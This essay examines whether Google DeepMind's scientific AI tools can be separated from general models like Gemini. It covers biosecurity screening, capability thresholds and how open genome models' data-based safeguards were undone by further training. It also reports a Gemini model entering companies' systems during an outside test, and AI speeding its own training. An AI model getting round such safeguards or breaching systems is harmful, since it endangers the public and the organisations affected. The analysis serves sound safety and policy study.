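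Judging the screening requires measuring how often it rejects legitimate research, as well as how often it correctly refuses harmful requests. A filter that refused every request about viruses would score very well on correct refusals but would be useless to people who develop vaccines.

### What Gemini can do in dangerous fields

The screening is necessary because of what Gemini learned in training. According to AI News (2026), frontier models such as Gemini have an increasingly detailed grasp of biology, and their training text also covers chemistry and computer security. A biologist using Co-Scientist needs much of this knowledge, but the model also has it when someone uses AlphaEvolve to schedule computing jobs, which requires no biology.

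Google DeepMind assesses such abilities under its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google added stronger safeguards. A model reaches the level for biological and chemical weapons if it would give significant help to people with limited resources. Google also sets lower alert thresholds so that its staff can respond before a model reaches a critical level.

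Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released in August 2025, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to its model card, the model had enough technical knowledge in some scenarios to trigger the warning, and Google needed more tests to decide whether it had reached the critical level. Google added safeguards in the meantime. The warning matters for Google's science systems because they often rely on Deep Think. Aletheia was built on it, and the extended Co-Scientist used a later version to write its furnace recipes.

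The framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, was more reassuring about weapons. Testers found that the model gave accurate and occasionally usable information, but that it was generally not new, complete or detailed enough to help an attacker significantly. In computer security, Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold but did not reach the critical level. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of tests but completed none from start to finish in a newer, harder set. In September 2026, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an outside test. The incident concerns the model family, not the science products.

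Google has released more capable models since these 2025 assessments, so the assessments are better evidence of the trend than of the current level of risk.

The AZB's *Google DeepMind Launches AI Bioresilience Program* describes how Google DeepMind studies biological misuse. Company staff first work out how someone might try to cause harm and what currently stands in the way. Experts then try to get dangerous help from Gemini, and controlled studies test whether the model helps people overcome those obstacles. This is better than only giving the model a biology exam, because a correct answer is dangerous only if the user can act on it and could not easily have found it elsewhere.

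One obstacle is practical skill. In a July 2026 essay on AI agents in science, Google DeepMind observed that general models have learned much of what papers and textbooks contain but lack the craft that scientists develop over years of practice, such as how to keep a difficult cell line alive. The same gap would hinder an attacker. But Google DeepMind also describes how users can now write "skills", detailed instructions that adapt an agent to a particular laboratory. If experienced scientists write down more of their craft in this form, and robots do more of the handling, the gap will hinder attackers less than it does now.

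A scaffold can also make a model more capable than the tests suggest. The AI co-mathematician did far better on Epoch AI's hardest problems than its main model did alone. Scaffolds could also improve performance on dangerous tasks, so a safety assessment should include the strongest scaffold and tools that users will have. Testing Gemini in a chat window would be a poor way to estimate what it could do inside Co-Scientist with a literature search, specialised biology models and many hours of computation.

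### What a bounded deployment removes

A bounded deployment limits access to the model. Google can decide who has an account, which goals Co-Scientist accepts, which tools its agents can call, and what they may do without approval. For an ordinary user who stays within the product, these limits can work nearly as well as using a narrow model.

The model's weights (parameters) stay the same, and Google also uses Gemini models in many other products. In *Gemini for Science*, Kohli and Matias announced three experimental research tools on the Google Labs site and new capabilities for Antigravity, in addition to the public Gemini app. If Co-Scientist refuses a question, the user can try another of these products. The refusal is useful only if the others also refuse, or if the user needs something that only Co-Scientist provides rather than knowledge that Gemini can supply in an ordinary conversation.

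The safeguards that Google describes differ in how far they extend:

| Safeguard | Protects other products with the same model? | Still works if someone steals the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist's screening of goals | No | No |
| Classifiers that check requests and answers | Only where Google installs them | No |
| Training the model to refuse | Mostly | Weakly, because further training can undo it |
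| Keeping hazardous material out of the training data | Yes | Yes, until the thief adds the material back |

Only the last one reduces what the model can do. According to The AZB, Google DeepMind's plans for the following six to twelve months include safer handling of high-risk biological training data, which could be a step in this direction. However, a model trained on less data about dangerous viruses is also less useful for developing treatments. A company could in principle train one model with this data for approved biologists and another without it for everyone else, but training a frontier model twice would be extremely expensive.

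According to the AZB, the company also acknowledges that no safeguard can completely prevent new forms of misuse. The argument from limited ability therefore fails for any system that contains Gemini. Drexler's argument for bounded services is compatible with this, but it then depends heavily on the operator's security and on whether the operator keeps the limits in place when a competitor offers a less restricted product.

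### Misuse of specialised biological models

A narrow model can do little outside its task, but the task itself may be dangerous. A model that designs proteins can design a toxin without any knowledge of computer security or law.

Wittmann and colleagues tested this risk in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science in October 2025. Companies that make DNA use screening software to compare orders with lists of known toxins and pathogens. The researchers used specialised protein-design tools to generate more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 hazardous proteins, and ran the DNA sequences for them through the software. Some of the programs missed many of them. After the developers improved the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work like the originals. The researchers did not make the proteins, so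 nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) presents a joint programme to prevent misuse of AI in biology and make society more resilient to outbreaks. The programme reportedly includes research on screening DNA orders by what a sequence would do instead of how closely it resembles a known one. Google DeepMind is also studying whether SynthID, its method for marking AI-generated content, could work for biological sequences. Such a mark would help trace designs from tools that add it, but would miss those from a model that someone runs privately.

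Other specialised models work with whole genomes. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used one called Evo to design about 300 genomes for phages, which are viruses that do not infect people. Sixteen of the genomes produced working viruses. Evo's developers had narrowed the model further by excluding viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants from its training data.

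That protection was incomplete. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained the freely available Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting the sequences of human-infecting viruses it had not seen. It could also identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity, though it scored only 0.6, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a weak ability would be of little use to an attacker, but the experiment shows that a limit based on training data may not last once anyone can download the model.

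These results weaken the case for narrow models, but narrow and general models still pose different risks. The dangers of a protein-design model lie in one field, so its developers know which experts to consult and DNA suppliers know what to look for. Gemini's developers have to consider biology, chemistry, computer security and anything else it may have learned. Specialised models also usually require a user who knows which question to ask and how to interpret the answer. A general agent can supply some of that expertise. Antigravity saves a biologist work by running ProtNLM, but an agent with fewer safeguards could run a specialised model for someone who would otherwise be unable to use it.

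A general model can be easier to control after release than a narrow one. Google runs Gemini on its own computers, so it can examine suspicious requests, improve its classifiers and close accounts. It cannot do this with AlphaFold 2, because DeepMind published the code and weights and people can run their own copies.

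## Whether the science can be separated from general AI

The claim that the science can be separated from general AI has two parts. The first is that researchers can get the scientific benefits of AI without anyone building general AI, and the second is that their work does not speed up the development of general AI. AlphaEvolve is a good test of both. Its predecessor, FunSearch, did similar work with a much weaker language model, so comparing the two systems gives some idea of what a frontier model adds. Google has also used AlphaEvolve to shorten Gemini's training and help design AI chips, which bears on the second part.

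### FunSearch and its code model

FunSearch has the same basic loop as AlphaEvolve, in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator scores them. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the cap set problem. The points in this problem are lists of n numbers, each 0, 1 or 2, and the aim is to choose as many points as possible without any three lying on a line. For n = 8 there are 6,561 points, and FunSearch found a set of 512, larger than any previously known.

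The language model wrote only the function that gives each point its priority. The researchers supplied the rest of the program, which adds points one at a time in order of priority and skips any that would complete a line. The function was short enough for the researchers to read, and by simplifying it they worked out a direct description of the 512 points.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues used Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 language model further trained on code. They preferred a fast model to a better but slower one, and drew about a million samples from Codey. They say their results were "not too sensitive" to the choice of model, as long as it had been trained on enough code. They also compared Codey with StarCoder, an open model for code.

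This is good evidence that some discoveries do not require a frontier model, but weaker evidence that they do not require a general one. Novikov and colleagues later described FunSearch's models as trained only on code, but Codey was built on PaLM 2, a general language model. StarCoder is closer to being narrow, although even a code model can write programs for many unrelated purposes.

### What a stronger model adds

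Novikov and colleagues compare AlphaEvolve with FunSearch as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it rewrites | One function, 10 to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Time to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | No benefit | Better results |

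A weak model can make up for poor suggestions with more attempts only if each attempt takes little computing to check. If each program takes 20 minutes to score, a million programs take about 333,000 hours, or three months on the 150 evaluators that FunSearch typically used. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing to score one program. At that rate, a million programs would take 100 million hours, while 2,000 would take 200,000 hours.

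FunSearch's success may not extend as well to sciences where ideas are slow to test. A laboratory that needs a week for each experiment cannot try a million ideas, so it benefits much more from a model whose first few suggestions are good. The case for a general model is therefore strongest in the fields where its outputs are hardest to check.

Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve with some of its parts removed, on matrix multiplication and touching spheres. They tested the version that used only a small language model just on matrix multiplication. Over three runs on each of several matrix sizes, that version did worse on average than the full system.

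That result is weaker evidence about general AI than it may seem. The full system combined a small model with a larger one, so removing the larger one reduced the variety of suggestions as well as their quality. The small model was presumably also a version of Gemini, in which case the test compared two general models. It shows that a more capable model helps on one mathematical problem, but it did not test whether a model trained only on code and mathematics would have done as well.

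### Reproductions outside Google

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but other developers have built similar systems. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source one. Its developers used it to improve programs that another AI agent had written for ten programming contests, raising their scores by about 2.3% on average. One of the improved programs would have finished second in its contest.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) examines whether smaller open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) can compete with expensive closed ones. It compares its own system with ShinkaEvolve and another open-source system, OpenEvolve, under matched conditions. It also notes that ThetaEvolve, which trains open-weight models by reinforcement learning, had equalled or beaten the best known solutions to some of AlphaEvolve's problems, so at least some of those problems do not require access to Gemini.

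But comparisons between these systems can be misleading. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, point out that the published comparisons for ShinkaEvolve, ThetaEvolve and a related system, TTT-Discover, used different prompts for different systems. A prompt can contain a lot of expert knowledge. For example, ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square suggests where to put the larger circles and which optimisation software to use. In Gideoni and colleagues' tests, ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that left out most of the advice.

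They then tested how much the elaborate search procedures contribute. One of their two simple alternatives, random sampling, asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other, sequential sampling, shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully and asks for more. Neither deliberately builds on the highest-scoring programs, as AlphaEvolve does. Each method had $20 to spend on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Four of the results show the range:

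| Problem (higher is better) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points that avoid small triangles | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Circles in a square | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Touching spheres in eleven dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. AlphaEvolve did much better on the touching spheres problem, but it probably had a larger budget and more guidance from experts.

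How people set up the problem mattered more. On one of the nine problems, a question about functions called the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the other methods reached the same figure. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions. All the methods they ran reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

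All of these tests used Gemini 2.5, a newer generation than the Gemini 2.0 models in AlphaEvolve, so they do not show that a small model would be enough. If anything, they make the general model look more important, because when a very simple scaffold does nearly as well as a complicated one, the results must come mostly from the model and the people who formulate the problem.

### AlphaGenome and other specialised models

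In other fields, specialised models still do the main scientific work. AlphaGenome predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AlphaGenome Aims to Decode DNA’s ‘Dark Matter’*, it can analyse up to a million letters of DNA at once, and it covers the 98% of the genome that does not code for proteins. Google DeepMind released the model openly in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026) reports that by then more than 3,000 scientists had used its online service, which handled about a million requests a day.

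*AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026) describes a database of AlphaGenome's predictions that Google DeepMind released on 8 September 2026. The database covers every possible single-letter change to the human genome. There are about nine billion, since each of the genome's roughly three billion letters can change into any of three others. Before the release, according to Fortune (2026), researchers had to run such a model on one variant at a time or test variants in the laboratory. At a million variants a day, the full set would take almost 25 years. Google DeepMind computed the predictions in advance, as it had with AlphaFold's protein structures, and the new database is more than 30 times as large as AlphaFold's.

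Each change has thousands of predicted effects in different types of cell. To make these predictions easier to use, Google DeepMind combined them into a single impact score, along with predictions from AlphaMissense, a specialised model for changes that alter proteins. A patient may have thousands of unusual variants, and the score helps researchers decide which to examine first. Researchers at the Broad Institute used it to find a variant that earlier work on a rare disease had overlooked. The variant affects DNM1, a gene strongly linked to a severe form of epilepsy. The underlying predictions suggested that it causes harm by making cells splice the gene's instructions in the wrong place, and experiments supported this.

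In another study, Gareth Hawkes of the University of Exeter used the Atlas with the genomes of more than 54,000 volunteers. He found 22% more links between non-coding DNA and blood protein levels by grouping rare variants by their predicted effects. Google DeepMind collaborated on both projects. It warns that nobody has validated AlphaGenome for clinical use.

These scientific benefits come from models that cannot do general tasks such as writing an email. The published database is narrower still, because it contains only predictions, so someone who copied it would not have AlphaGenome itself. AlphaFold 3 is also specialised, as are Google DeepMind's weather models, such as GraphCast, which learned from decades of weather data. Google DeepMind also lists AlphaEarth, which maps the planet, among its current projects. The first half of Separability therefore holds for an important part of science,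 at least where researchers have a large, well-organised dataset.

### Gemini as the user of specialised models

Google's newer products often combine the two kinds of model. In May 2026, Kohli and Matias announced Science Skills, a package that lets an AI agent use more than 30 life science databases and tools, including the AlphaFold database and AlphaGenome. If a biologist asks the Gemini agent in Antigravity which of 50 variants is most likely to disrupt a gene, Gemini selects AlphaGenome, sends it the variants in the required format, and explains the result. AlphaGenome makes the prediction, so Gemini does not have to model how DNA regulates genes.

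In this arrangement Gemini is useful but replaceable, because the biologist could get the same scores, with more work, by looking up the variants on the Atlas website. If Google withdrew Gemini, the Atlas would still exist, but all that would remain of Co-Scientist is the software built around the model.

Combining a specialised model with a general one can help to sell the general one, even if neither needs the other to work. Google offers 10,000 scientists free use of Antigravity at its highest usage tier, according to Kohli and Matias. Researchers who come for AlphaGenome may well become regular users of a general agent.

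### How AlphaEvolve has helped to build Gemini

AlphaEvolve directly contradicts the second half of Separability, because Google used it to make Gemini's training faster.

Training a language model mostly involves multiplying enormous matrices. The programs that do this on AI chips are called kernels. A chip cannot hold a whole matrix in its fastest memory, so the kernel cuts the matrix into tiles. If the tiles are too small, the chip spends too much time moving data, and if they are too large, they do not fit. The best tile size also varies with the shape of the matrix, and engineers used to spend months working out rules for choosing the size.

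Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write such a rule for an important kernel in Gemini's training. The evaluator measured the kernel's running time on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. It used half of a collection of real matrix shapes for the search and the other half for testing. The rule changes only how the kernel divides up the work, so a bad one could have slowed the kernel but not produced wrong answers. The work took days and produced a rule that made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

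These two figures show roughly how much of the training time the kernel had taken up. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 1/1.23, or about 81.3%, of its former time, which is a saving of 18.7%. If the kernel's share of training time was f, then

0.187 × f = 0.01,

so f is about 5.3%. If "23% faster" instead means that the kernel takes 23% less time, f is 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. Either way, the kernel accounted for only 4 to 5% of training time, so even a kernel that took no time at all could not have saved more than that.

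AlphaEvolve also worked on attention, the step in which a language model relates each part of a text to the others. It made the attention kernel of one widely used model 32% faster and the code around it 15% faster. The model was already in use, so the improvement reduced the computing time needed to produce answers but did not shorten training.

AlphaEvolve's first contribution to chip design was to find some unnecessary bits in a circuit for multiplying matrices. Google's engineers confirmed that removing them was safe. But the tools that later turn the design into a physical circuit had independently found the same improvement, so the finished chip would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

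By May 2026, Novikov and colleagues were describing AlphaEvolve as a regular tool in the design of the next TPUs. Dean said AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the new chips. He gave no figure for the improvement, and one efficient circuit may barely affect the speed of a whole chip.

Google also sells AlphaEvolve to other companies. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest language-model-style networks. That is a much bigger improvement than Gemini's 1%, perhaps because Google's engineers had already spent years making Gemini's training efficient.

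### Comparing 1% with the usual rate of progress

A saving of 1% on a frontier training run is worth a lot of money, but it is small beside what researchers achieve anyway. Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If it triples, the same model takes a third of the computation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several estimates of how fast it grows. Cutting training time by 1% is similar to raising efficiency by a factor of 1/0.99, so if efficiency grows g-fold each year, the saving is worth

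365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln(g)

days of ordinary progress.

| Estimated growth in a year | Days of progress equal to a 1% saving |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 4.0 |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 3.3 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 2.9 |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 1.6 |

On these estimates, AlphaEvolve's new rule brought Gemini forward by less than a week. Twenty independent improvements of the same size would bring it forward by about two months at the threefold rate. The calculation leaves out the time saved for engineers, which could matter more in the long run because they can work on something else instead of spending months on tile sizes.

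### Whether the feedback could sustain itself

Small improvements would matter more if they built on one another. A better Gemini improves AlphaEvolve, which can then make the next Gemini cheaper to train. Cunningham and colleagues ask when a loop like this would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. By one estimate, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 0.065 points, and 1% more research effort eventually produces 1% more efficiency. If each extra point on the index adds r% to research effort, the original 1% gain leads to a further gain of 0.065 × r%. The acceleration sustains itself if this further gain is more than 1%, because each round is then bigger than the last. That requires r to be above about 15.

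To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues compare two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. When the older model came out, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. This is well below the threshold, and they think the staff's estimate was very likely too high. But they expect the effect of each point to keep growing, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

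A feedback loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. With r at 9, a 1% gain leads to a further 0.585%, then 0.34%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. AlphaEvolve's contribution would eventually equal about eight days of progress at the threefold rate, rather than three days. Strictly speaking, any such contribution makes Separability false, but for now it is small enough to give little cause for alarm.

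Cunningham and colleagues also explain why it may stay small. A kernel that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can at most double in speed, whereas some other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds. As one part of training gets faster, the slower parts take up more of the total time. They expect AI to help most with work that is cheap to check, such as making existing code run faster. Testing whether a new network design is better requires training a model with it, which can be very expensive.

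The resulting progress could also be uneven, with AI systems improving rapidly at tasks where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics and coding, and much less at others. AlphaEvolve would benefit from this more than Co-Scientist, whose hypotheses have to be tested in a laboratory.

### Mathematical training in Gemini's products

Olympiad mathematics has probably influenced Gemini more directly. Google sold subscribers a variant of the gold-medal model, and AlphaProof, a specialised system for mathematics, reportedly supplied training data for Deep Think, a general product.

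Google has not published a comparison of the same Gemini model with and without the mathematics training, so how much that training improved it at other tasks is unknown.

Google trains Gemini on mathematics and programming, which both require long chains of reasoning, and leaves predicting the effects of DNA variants to AlphaGenome. This makes sense commercially. Many of Gemini's users want help with a spreadsheet or a computer program, but very few need to know the effect of a mutation, and those who do can call AlphaGenome as a tool. This division also suggests that scientific fields differ in how much they contribute to general AI. Frontier models are made of mathematics and code, so a system that discovers better algorithms can improve them directly, for example by shortening a training run, which a catalogue of DNA variants cannot do.

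If Hassabis is right that progress will come from combining general models with the search methods of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, narrow systems will contribute still more to general ones. People can also carry methods from one kind of research to the other, as Jumper may have done when he moved from AlphaFold to Google's coding models.

### What general models give back to science

A supporter of Google's approach could accept all this and still argue that the exchange benefits science too. AlphaEvolve has improved several specialised models, including one that corrects DNA sequencing errors. Novikov and colleagues also reported in May 2026 that it raised the accuracy of Google's models for predicting natural disasters by 5% across 20 types of hazard. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug and materials research, used AlphaEvolve to speed up its models of the forces between atoms about fourfold.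 If general AI improves narrow tools, a country that gave it up would have worse narrow tools as well.

This is a strong argument that the separation would have drawbacks. It does not show that science needs general AI, because all of these models existed before AlphaEvolve improved them. A fourfold increase in speed is useful to a chemist, but a laboratory without AlphaEvolve could often get the same result by running the old program for longer.

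The reply about money is less convincing. Companies can spend their income from general AI on more chips and research, and Cunningham and colleagues model this as another feedback loop. They cite estimates that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, though investors still fund most of the companies' spending. Some of Google's income from Gemini may well pay for free scientific databases. But Alphabet paid for AlphaFold 2 well before Gemini existed, and the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public body, helped publish its predictions. A government could also fund the next AlphaGenome, although it might have trouble matching the salaries and computing power now available for general AI.

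Google created Gemini mainly to compete with OpenAI, and would almost certainly have built it even if nobody had thought of AlphaEvolve. A mathematician who uses AlphaEvolve today therefore does very little to bring general AI into existence. But a government that forbids frontier models would also give up AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist in their present form, while AlphaGenome could continue.
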